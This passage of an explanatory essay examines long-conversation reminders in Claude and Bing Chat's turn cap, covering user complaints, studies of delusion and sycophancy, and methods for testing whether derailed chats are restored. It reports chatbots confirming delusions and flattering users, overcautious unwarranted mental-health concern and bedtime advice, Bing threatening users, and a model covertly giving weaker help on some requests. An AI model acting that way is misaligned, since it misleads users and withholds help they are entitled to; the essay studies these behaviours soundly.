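The findings probably apply best to the short style rules in Claude's reminder. A rule against emojis is much like a rule about bullet points, and a program can check both. Most of the reminder's text concerns theories, mental health and honest feedback, where the right reply depends on the person. In the ADHD experiment, more symptoms meant a higher score, but more criticism or concern doesn't always make a reply better. A chatbot that questioned every idea and asked about the user's health in every message would stick closely to the reminder's topics but serve most users badly. Leins and colleagues did not measure how natural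 the conversations were, so we can't tell from their results whether the designs that held the persona best also made the student tiresome to talk to.

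## How the measures go wrong for users: lost threads and abrupt changes of tone

Experiments on reminders measure how closely a model follows its instructions, and seldom record how users experience the change. The main evidence on that comes from what users of Bing Chat and Claude wrote when their chats changed. Bing users mostly complained about what they had lost, while some Claude users, who kept their conversations, felt that the chatbot had turned against them.

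### Bing Chat: a lost thread and a lost character

The five-turn cap of February 2023 interrupted people's work, including the tester's planning of a programming class. Microsoft wrote in a 21 February post, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good*, that users wanted longer chats partly to "search more effectively." The cap was therefore a nuisance even to people who used Bing Chat only as a search engine.

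Other testers missed Sydney. Creative Collaboration's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023), a repost of an 18 February Ars Technica report, says Microsoft had sharply reduced the chatbot's ability to threaten users, have "existential meltdowns" or declare its love. Gizmodo reported that Reddit users kept prompting the chatbot for a hint that the old character was still there.

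Some complaints had little to do with conversation length. Jacob Aron, a news editor at New Scientist, tweeted that Microsoft had restricted Bing "to the point of being useless." Aron seems to have gained access only after the restrictions began, so he had no earlier long chats to compare. Futurism, which quoted the tweet, found that Bing politely refused to continue when asked almost any question beyond simple facts. On 21 February Windows Latest (2023) called the chatbot "very dumbed down" and reported that Microsoft had turned off several features, including one for creating questionnaires.

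A turn cap can't explain a refusal in the first turn or the loss of a feature that needs only one reply. Fortune (2023) nevertheless attributed Bing's calmer tone mostly to shorter conversations. That may be right for outbursts that came late in a chat, but Microsoft's ban on discussing Bing itself began on the same day as the cap. The cap clearly made users lose the thread of their conversations, but it is uncertain how much it contributed to the loss of Bing's earlier personality.

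### Claude: a collaborator turned critic

Anthropic's reminder left the conversation in place, so a novelist could still refer to the second chapter. Users complained instead about Claude's manner. In UX Magazine, Bernard Fitzgerald, who writes about AI and interface design, describes a user with expertise in AI alignment who was developing a theory with Claude. The user felt betrayed and angry when the instruction to criticise theories appeared in the reasoning Claude displays before replying. Fitzgerald doesn't name the user or quote the conversation, so the story illustrates the complaint but is weak evidence for it.

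Fitzgerald quotes the user whose long chats all turned into discussions of the reminders, and who found Claude "unusable for extended conversation" as a result. This could happen if the user notices the instructions and asks about them. The question and Claude's answer then become part of the context, so when the next reminder arrives, the model already has a discussion of reminders to continue.

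Some people resented the mental health instructions most. A commenter on the original Substack version of the UX Magazine article objected that a company "has no right to pathologize me" and may intervene only when a request is illegal.

A suggestion that someone is unwell can easily be wrong. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, had a model play distressed users, some with delusional beliefs and some without. In one condition, the chatbots had to judge before each reply whether the user was delusional. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns in conversations without delusions. Another small model, OLMo 3 7B, missed 80% of the delusional turns. Claude is far more capable than either, but it receives the reminder to watch for such signs in long conversations of every kind, most with people who are well.

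The same mistake can happen in role-play. The reminder includes an instruction to break character if the user seems confused or at risk. Suppose the novelist is writing dialogue with Claude for a narrator who is losing touch with reality. The narrator's lines contain the signs that the instruction describes, so Claude may break character to ask whether the novelist is all right. Even if the novelist explains, the question stays in the context and may make later scenes more guarded.

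### Whether to hide the reminder

Fitzgerald objects especially to the reminder's visibility, comparing it to a restaurant manager telling a waiter over an intercom to stop being friendly to a customer. The article's first demand is that Anthropic keep such instructions out of the displayed reasoning. Its demands also include clear information about any change in behaviour and users' explicit consent beforehand. These demands conflict, because users cannot consent to an instruction that Anthropic hides from them. The Substack commenter also objected to hiding the reminder, arguing that background surveillance is still surveillance.

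Anthropic's later experience suggests that hidden measures also damage trust. In June 2026, users discovered that the company had set Claude Fable 5 to give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the person asking. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the measure visible (Willison, 2026). The company wrote, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

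That case concerned deliberately weaker answers, which are more serious to conceal than a request for candour. But hiding the reminder would leave the change of tone in place and remove the user's only clue to its cause. The user might then assume that Claude had reacted to something personal. A short, plain notice that Claude rechecks its instructions in long chats and may become more critical would explain the change without showing the user 526 words about mania and flattery.

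### Why the change is abrupt

A length threshold switches on all eight passages of the reminder at once. By then, the user has had dozens of replies to learn how Claude responds to ideas, jokes and bad news. The model's attention also tends to favour the newest text, so the instructions may take effect in the next reply.

Gradual drift makes an abrupt change of tone look larger. Suppose a reader scores how approving each reply is, from 0 to 10. The first replies score 5. Over 60 turns the score rises by 0.05 a turn to 8, too slowly for the user to notice. The reminder then brings the next reply down to 4. The user sees a fall of 4 points in one turn, 80 times the size of any earlier change. But 3 of those points only undo the drift, so the new reply is just 1 point less approving than the first ones.

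That last point helps show whether the reminder restores the original manner or imposes a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's published prompt lacked half of the passages, so if the model received the same text, a user could have first seen the effects of the rule about candid feedback on turn 60.

A standing instruction avoids the abrupt change of tone. If Claude criticises the novelist's first paragraph, the novelist learns within a few replies how Claude responds to drafts and can decide whether to continue. The same criticism on turn 60, after long encouragement, also gives the novelist reason to doubt the earlier praise. But a standing instruction may lose influence as the chat grows, which is why reminders are used. A standing instruction also makes the chatbot more critical in short chats, where there may be nothing to correct.

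Bing's cap was as sudden as Anthropic's long-conversation reminder, but Microsoft published the limit and soon added a counter, so users could save a draft before the fifth turn. Anthropic has not published the reminder's threshold. Bing's clearing of the context was also annoying, but it implied nothing about the user.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, draw on counselling practice to argue that abrupt safety responses can leave distressed people feeling rejected or ashamed. They cite a user of the social network RedNote who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning cut the exchange short. To soften the transition, they propose explaining the limits before any crisis. If a limit applies later, they say the chatbot should acknowledge the user's feelings, explain the rule in plain words, make clear that the user is not to blame, and offer a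 choice of next steps.

Ni and Yang present this as an untested hypothesis. They mainly discuss conversations that a chatbot stops, whereas Claude continues after a reminder, but their advice about explaining limits early applies to both. A slow transition is risky if someone is in danger, because the chatbot may spend several replies preparing the person for something it should say immediately.

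### Whether the colder tone is a fault

Fitzgerald argues that the reminder treats long engagement as inherently suspicious and will make people who see it doubt their own minds. The copied text does not directly support the first claim. It does not describe long conversations as a warning sign, and it includes an instruction for Claude to be kind when it criticises. Fitzgerald also describes the rule against opening with praise as an order to stop acknowledging that ideas are valuable, which would be a much broader rule. But if Anthropic's software sends instructions about psychosis because a chat is long, a user can reasonably infer that the length caused concern.

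Length does raise the risk. Moore found more delusion-linked behaviour when models read more of the earlier conversation. But after a chatbot has agreed with a user for 60 turns, any correction has to be less agreeable than the replies before it. A woman who believes her neighbour's porch light is sending messages will probably find a sceptical answer cold, however gently the chatbot words it.

*Lost in Delusion* helps separate agreement from warmth. Aquilina and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models, and matched each delusional conversation with one in which the user was equally distressed but not delusional. In the delusional conversations, the longer a model had gone on accepting the user's premises, the less often it directed the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In the matched conversations, accepting the user's premises went with slightly more such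 advice (+0.26). Emotional validation went with less such advice in both kinds of conversation, so warmth was also a problem, but it did not explain why the two kinds differed.

A chatbot can also avoid endorsing delusions without being very cold. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, but on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions, Haiku scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. The comparison is rough, because raters agreed only modestly about dismissiveness, but it suggests that some of the coldness users dislike is avoidable.

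The researchers in that experiment supplied their own minimal system prompt, so Haiku's manner did not come from Anthropic's reminder. Anthropic has written that it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more than its sister models, and found in testing that this could feel excessive. Someone who thought Haiku cold in autumn 2025 may have been reacting partly to its training.

Anthropic's figures also show a drawback of training Claude Opus 4.5 to push back less. The company had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected for ones that had gone wrong. Opus 4.5 also did very well in Anthropic's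 other sycophancy tests, which started new conversations.

Some models become more careful as a conversation grows, without a length threshold. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) reports a test of five models with three different amounts of the same escalating delusional conversation. With more history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Those two seem to have treated the longer record of the delusion as evidence that something was wrong. Such a model can become firmer with the woman and her porch light without interrupting a long proofreading session.

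According to Aquilina and colleagues' summary of clinical guidance for psychosis, a clinician should acknowledge the person's distress without endorsing the belief, and should avoid blunt confrontation, which can make the person defensive. By that standard, the critics have a good case against a sudden, general change of tone, but not against correction itself. A chatbot could tell the woman that the blinking light must be frightening, admit that it was wrong to treat the flashes as a code, and suggest that she ask someone she trusts to look at the light.

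Studies of refusals also suggest that the way a chatbot refuses matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded to a request accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how users escalated or gave up when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a constructive next step.

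Good delivery won't satisfy everyone, though. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some participants objected to a chatbot that questioned their choices. One found it strange that the chatbot challenged a decision not to vote, and another was "startled" by its aggression, though others found the same chatbot playful. Some people may not want a chatbot to challenge them, whether early or late in a conversation.

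### What evidence would decide between them

Users compare Claude's new manner with its previous reply, while defenders of the reminder compare it with how Claude is supposed to behave. Several measurements could help settle which comparison is fairer.

| What to measure | Result that would favour the critics | Result that would favour the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Tone after the reminder, compared with the first few replies in the same chat | Much colder than the opening | About the same as the opening |
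| Change of tone in long chats without flattery or false beliefs | Large | Small |
| Accuracy of the new criticisms, as judged by people who know the subject | Mostly unfounded | Mostly sound |
| Concerns about mental health, as judged by clinicians who read the whole chat | Mostly misplaced | Mostly justified |
| What users do afterwards | They leave with the same beliefs and less trust | They correct mistakes or seek help |

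The results might differ between groups of users. The reminder could be right for most people with delusions but wrong for most novelists, and then the length threshold would be more at fault than the wording. To attribute any of these results to the reminder, Anthropic would also need to compare them with results from similar long chats without it.

Forum complaints can't provide these measurements. Three hundred angry posts might come from a group of 1,000 people who received a reminder or from a group of a million. People who barely noticed the change, or who dropped a bad idea after Claude criticised it, have little reason to post. A man who is told his theory is wrong after weeks of praise will probably be annoyed whether or not it is wrong, so his anger is poor evidence of whether the criticism was right.

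Polls have the same weakness. An Android Authority article criticized Claude for becoming pushy and opinionated, and included a poll on whether readers had noticed the same change. The poll's 631 votes came from people who had chosen to open an article on that subject. The article also attributed the change to recent models, not a reminder, so even a reliable count would not isolate the reminder's effect.

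Complaints can reveal problems a company did not think to measure. Anthropic could have thoroughly tested the reminder's effect on flattery without discovering that users were reading the reminder in Claude's reasoning and then talking mostly about that.

### The advice to go to sleep

In 2026, many users reported that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found hundreds of such reports on Reddit, going back months. Claude told one user to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight" and often gave another the same advice at about 8:30 in the morning. Some people found the advice thoughtful, and others irritating.

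Noqta (2026), a company blog, attributed the habit of recommending rest to the wellbeing instructions in Claude's system prompt, together with a long-conversation reminder that repeats them after a certain number of tokens. This explanation is plausible because the reminder's tag contains the words "long conversation," and its 2025 text contains an instruction to make sure that the user is approaching things in a healthy way. A model could easily respond to those two cues by advising the user to rest.

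Other details fit this explanation less well. The passage on wellbeing mentions eating and exercise but not sleep. Noqta itself reported that the advice sometimes came after a brief coding session, before a length threshold should have applied. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. That suggests training is the cause, because the company could change a reminder's wording without waiting for a new model. But McAllister did not explain the cause, and he was writing a short post on X rather than reporting the results of an investigation.

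Outside experts offered Quiroz-Gutierrez further explanations. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data that people use in similar situations. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded an AI research company, thought a hidden system prompt might be responsible, or that the model might produce closing phrases when its context window was nearly full. Users speculated that Anthropic wanted to save computing power, which Quiroz-Gutierrez considered unlikely.

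Most of these explanations predict more bedtime advice in long chats, so finding it there does little to distinguish between them. A better test would compare the turns before and after the reminder first appears. If the reminder is the cause, the advice should become much more common at that point. If training is the cause, the advice should also appear in chats that never received a reminder. If a full context is the cause, the advice should depend on how much room is left in the context window. Anthropic has the logs to check this, but users can't see when most of these conditions change.

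The same difficulty arose that spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users complained that its work had got worse, and in April 2026 Anthropic traced the reports to three separate issues. One was a decision on 4 March to lower the tool's default reasoning effort, which the company reversed on 7 April. The users were right that the work had declined, but they could not have known from their experience alone that the decline had three causes.

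## Testing whether a conversation has been put right

A deployer, unlike its users, can test directly whether a remedy works. It can save a conversation that has gone wrong, continue it from the same point in several ways, and compare the replies.

### Four continuations of one conversation

Such a test could run as follows:

1. Reviewers collect long conversations that have gone wrong, by a rule they set beforehand. The deployer saves each one with the user's newest message still unanswered.
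2. The model answers that message under four conditions: with no measure, with a reminder, with a cleared context, and with a cleared context plus a summary of the earlier conversation.
3. Raters score the four replies without knowing which condition produced which.
4. The deployer stops the reminder, continues the conversations for several more turns, and has the raters score them again.
5. The deployer repeats all of this with ordinary long conversations in which nothing has gone wrong.

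The test needs a condition with no measure because the reviewers chose the conversation for its bad replies, and some of those were partly chance. The same model might have written a better reply on a second attempt. Moore found a large effect of this kind in the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions. The original replies, mostly by GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again with no remedy, the rate was 50.3%. ChatGPT's own system prompt or memory, which the rerun lacked, may explain part of the difference. Even so, a deployer that compared only the replies before and after a useless reminder could credit it with an improvement of 36 points.

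The summary needs care too, because a bad one can carry the problem into the new context. Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, and this cut by 39% the odds that the models would direct the user to help. The researchers suspect that the summaries repeated the delusion. A better summary of the porch light conversation would record that the woman has seen flashes and kept a table of them, and that nobody has confirmed that the flashes mean anything.

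A summary of the conversation should also keep any warning signs. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compared conversations in which one user message contained five warning signs with others in which the signs were spread across several messages. Four models, including GPT-5.5, met support workers' standards in 31–51% of conversations when the signs came together and 3–7% when they were spread out. A summary that gathers scattered signs might therefore work better than the full conversation, while clearing the context without a summary would lose them.

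### Why a fresh conversation cannot test restoration

A model can do well in a fresh conversation whether or not the reminder works, because there are no bad replies to recover from. Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to sustain delusional content, and a fresh conversation leaves those messages out.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. In its December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. When it had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun, it responded appropriately 36% of the time. The earlier replies may not explain the whole gap, because the single messages were synthetic and may have been easier to judge.

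Some models do better with the conversation history than without it, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. GPT-4o did worse, and its average risk score rose from 0.77 out of 3 with no history to 2.12 after a delusional conversation of about 30,000 tokens. A test in fresh conversations would therefore have underrated Claude and overrated GPT-4o.

### Five outcomes to score separately

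| Outcome | What the raters judge | A good result in the porch light conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Whether the reply follows the system prompt | It is supportive, as the deployer asked |
| Accuracy | Whether it treats a false or unproven claim as true | It does not call the flashes a message |
| Usefulness | Whether it helps with the user's task | It suggests ways to find out why the light blinks |
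| Change of tone | How much warmer or colder it is than the previous reply | It disagrees without turning cold |
| Durability | Whether the other scores hold after the reminder stops | Five turns later, it still declines to extend the table |

A single overall score would hide conflicts between these outcomes. A cleared context might score best for accuracy and worst for usefulness, because the model no longer has the earlier messages that show what "the table" refers to. Warmth can also rise while accuracy stays poor. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four models never recognised a simulated user's delusion but offered more emotional support as the user got worse, so a rater who scored only support would have recorded an improvement.

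Researchers have built scales for some of these outcomes. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) separately scores whether a chatbot confirms a delusion, enables harm, and directs the user to help. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides a severity scale for real conversations with Claude. The criteria for its worst level include explicit confirmation of delusional beliefs and the user rarely pushing back. Raters in a restoration test should leave out the criterion about pushback, since it describes the user and not the reply.

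People judge some outcomes much more consistently than others. The human raters in Aquilina and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a chatbot had confirmed a delusion (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether it had dismissed the user's emotions (0.27). A deployer will probably need more raters or more conversations to measure tone.

Durability is also difficult to test because a user's next message depends on the reply. Suppose the woman's next message in the log is "Great, add tonight's flashes too." That makes sense after the original reply, but not after one that questions the whole table. If the deployer uses a simulated user instead, the conversations with and without the measure soon differ in other ways too. Aquilina and colleagues name this as a weakness of their own comparison and suggest replaying frozen histories. A deployer could use frozen histories for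 the first reply and simulated or volunteer users for the later turns, and report the two results separately. It can't skip the later turns, because Leins and colleagues found that a reminder's benefit faded quickly once the reminder had left the context.

### Hiding the condition from the raters

A rater who knows that a reply followed a reminder may look for signs that the reminder worked. Deleting the reminder from the transcript does not fully solve this. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared repeated grounding prompts, a single safety instruction and no intervention in 27 simulated conversations. They removed all the prompts before scoring, but a program could still identify which of the three conditions a conversation came from in 55.6% of cases, using only the chatbot's text, against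 33.3% by chance.

Raters would spot cleared contexts even more easily, since the chatbot may ask what the user is talking about. The deployer could have raters guess the condition after scoring each reply, then check whether the results change when it counts only the replies they guessed wrong. It could also show the accuracy raters only the claim and the passage that answers it.

Many studies use a language model as the rater, which is inexpensive but adds errors. Moore's automated judge matched human labels 77.9% of the time. People should therefore rate at least a sample of the replies themselves, before they see the model's ratings.

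### Published tests on conversations already gone wrong

Anthropic's wellbeing post describes a test with the same starting point. The company took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button, and had newer models take over partway through. Each model read the older model's replies as its own, a technique called prefilling. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

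So a newer model can often recover from an older one's replies, at least on this subject. On the sycophancy version of the test, the models ranked differently, and Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations. Neither test compared remedies. Anthropic changed only the model, and ran these evaluations without a system prompt to see the models' underlying tendencies.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, did compare remedies, with seven open models and two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. One question is whether toads are frogs (they are). In the test conversation, the user insists more and more strongly on a wrong answer, then stops. Shnaidman measured how much probability the model still gave to that wrong answer, minus what it gave in a fresh conversation:

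gap = p(wrong answer after the remedy) − p(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

On questions about common misconceptions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.17 in a fresh conversation and 0.90 after the pressure. An instruction to ignore the pressure lowered it only to 0.67, still 0.50 above the fresh conversation. For Qwen2.5-14B, the remaining gap was only 0.04 on the same questions but 0.27 on a harder set.

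Each combination of a model and a question set counted as restored if its averages came very close to those in fresh conversations.

| Remedy | Earlier conversation | Restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | Kept | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the pressure | Kept | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | Kept | 3 |
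| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts of the task | Replaced | 12 |
| Cleared context | Removed | 14 |

The system instruction is the closest of these to a deployer's reminder. It restored only two combinations, but the criterion was strict enough that a remedy could help a good deal and still fail. Neutral conversations left almost no gap, so length was not the cause of the problem.

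Removing only some of the user's pushes did not eliminate the gap either. In five badly affected combinations, the average gap was 0.46 with the whole conversation and 0.28 without the two strongest pushes. It reached zero only when Shnaidman removed every push. A Claude user who edits an earlier message to escape a bad conversation may therefore have to go back to before the trouble started, even if it only became obvious later.

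Shnaidman found that adding trusted evidence about the question worked well even with the conversation still in place. Accuracy rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a plain request to ignore the pressure. The evidence came from the answer key, so the result is an upper limit, but it suggests that a specific fact can help more than a general instruction to think critically. A deployer will rarely have such a fact about a detail of a user's life, such as a porch light.

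The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and Shnaidman's exploratory tests with open-ended answers gave weaker and less consistent results. The conversations also included both pressure from the user and the model's own wrong answers, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final score. They replayed the user's messages from 2,973 conversations on tasks such as coding and mathematics, but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the original reply's length, so the gain came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the conversation.

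The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had several chances to improve, because the researchers tried about six positions in each, and most replacements made no difference. But the finding suggests that a few replies may cause much of the problem, in which case clearing the whole context removes more than necessary.

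*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tests something close to the condition with a cleared context and a summary. Two models had got stuck while revising a text to meet requirements that a program checked. They continued from the same point with either the full history or only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. Clearing the history raised the success rate from 10.8% to 21.7% for a Llama model and from 3.3% to 8.3% for a GLM model. Most attempts still failed, so the history was not the main obstacle.

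### Standing instructions in 2026 system cards

Anthropic also tests long conversations before it releases a model, and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A second Claude model plays the user, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's experts wrote. For suicide and self-harm, the Claude Fable 5.1 card shows the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

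| Model | No system prompt | Claude app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, but the system prompt clearly helped all four. Anthropic had revised Fable 5.1's prompt before launch to correct weaknesses that testers found. If Anthropic measured the improvement on the same scenarios, new scenarios might show a smaller gain.

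In these conversations, the system prompt is in place from the first message. They show that standing instructions can prevent bad replies, but not whether adding the same instructions at turn 60 would repair a conversation. According to the card, reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which is a weakness that matters in long chats.

A deployer should also run its tests through the product that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared chatbots' consumer apps with the developer interfaces that researchers usually test, because ordinary users talk to the apps. A test through the developer interface would leave out any reminder that the app's software inserts, unless the tester added it.

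### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose that 10% of replies are bad without a reminder and 5% with one. Both rates are assumptions. The usual formula for the number of conversations in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

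Anthropic's results for self-harm conversations can replace the assumed starting rate. The table still assumes that the reminder halves the rate.

| Bad replies without a reminder | Source of the rate | With a reminder | Conversations per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Assumed | 5% | 430 |
| 9% | Opus 4.5 | 4.5% | 480 |
| 27% | Sonnet 4.5 | 13.5% | 135 |
| 64% | Opus 4.1 | 32% | 35 |

The worse the model, the easier it is to show that a remedy works. If the deployer compares each of three remedies with no remedy, any of the three comparisons could show a false success by chance. Dividing the 5% risk of a false success among them raises the first figure from 430 to about 580.

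Using the same conversations in every condition can reduce the number of conversations needed. If the reminder repaired half of the bad replies and spoiled no good ones, about 160 conversations would be enough to detect the fall from 10% to 5%. Rater errors increase the number. If raters caught 80% of bad replies and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones, they would report rates of 17% and 13.5% instead of 10% and 5%, and the formula gives about 1,650 conversations per condition.

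A deployer also learns less from ten replies in one conversation than from one reply in each of ten conversations, because replies in the same conversation share a user and a history. Moore's 589 histories, for instance, came from only 18 people.

### False alarms in ordinary conversations

The fifth step of the test uses ordinary conversations to measure how often a reminder causes problems where there were none. Suppose 20 of 10,000 long conversations involve a crisis, and the reminder prompts unwarranted concern in 2% of the other 9,980. Even if it helps in all 20 crises, it produces about 200 false alarms, or ten for every real crisis.

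Both inputs are again assumptions, and published figures are only rough substitutes. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week (7 in 10,000) may be experiencing psychosis or mania. This is a share of users rather than of long conversations, where the rate may well be higher. For false alarms, the Fable 5.1 system card gives a refusal rate of 0.45% on harmless questions about suicide and self-harm in the Claude app. Refusing a question is different from expressing needless concern, which may be more common.

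| Crises per 10,000 conversations | Rate of false alarms | False alarms | False alarms per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (assumed) | 2% (assumed) | 200 | 10 |
| 7 (OpenAI) | 2% (assumed) | 200 | 29 |
| 20 (assumed) | 0.45% (Anthropic) | 45 | 2 |
| 7 (OpenAI) | 0.45% (Anthropic) | 45 | 6 |

False alarms outnumber crises in every row because crises are so rare. That alone does not make the reminder a mistake. Asking ten people who are well a gentle question may be justified if it helps one person in danger, but suggesting to ten such people that they may be psychotic probably is not. The raters should therefore count the false alarms and record what the chatbot wrote in each one.

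Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a fairly large sample. If 20 of 1,000 ordinary conversations produce false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%. Finding enough crises is harder. If 20 in 10,000 long conversations involve a crisis, a deployer would have to search about 215,000 to collect 430 crises, which only a company with the logs could do.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic reported about their own measures

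Microsoft's posts about the turn cap gave no rate of bad replies before or after it took effect. Anthropic has published much more about its models' behaviour, including the effects of system prompts and retraining. Its system cards show results with and without the system prompt, and according to the card for Fable 5, prompt updates largely corrected a decline in the model's handling of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic also reported that, after it added training data on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for such advice.

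The wellbeing post does not mention the long-conversation reminder, and its tests ran without the system prompt that explains the reminder. The system-prompt comparisons can't show the reminder's effect either, because they vary the instructions at the start of a conversation. Anthropic already has a set of saved conversations from older models and a way to score how newer models continue them. It could test the reminder by running the same conversations twice more, once with the Claude app's system prompt alone and once with the reminder also attached to the user's last message.
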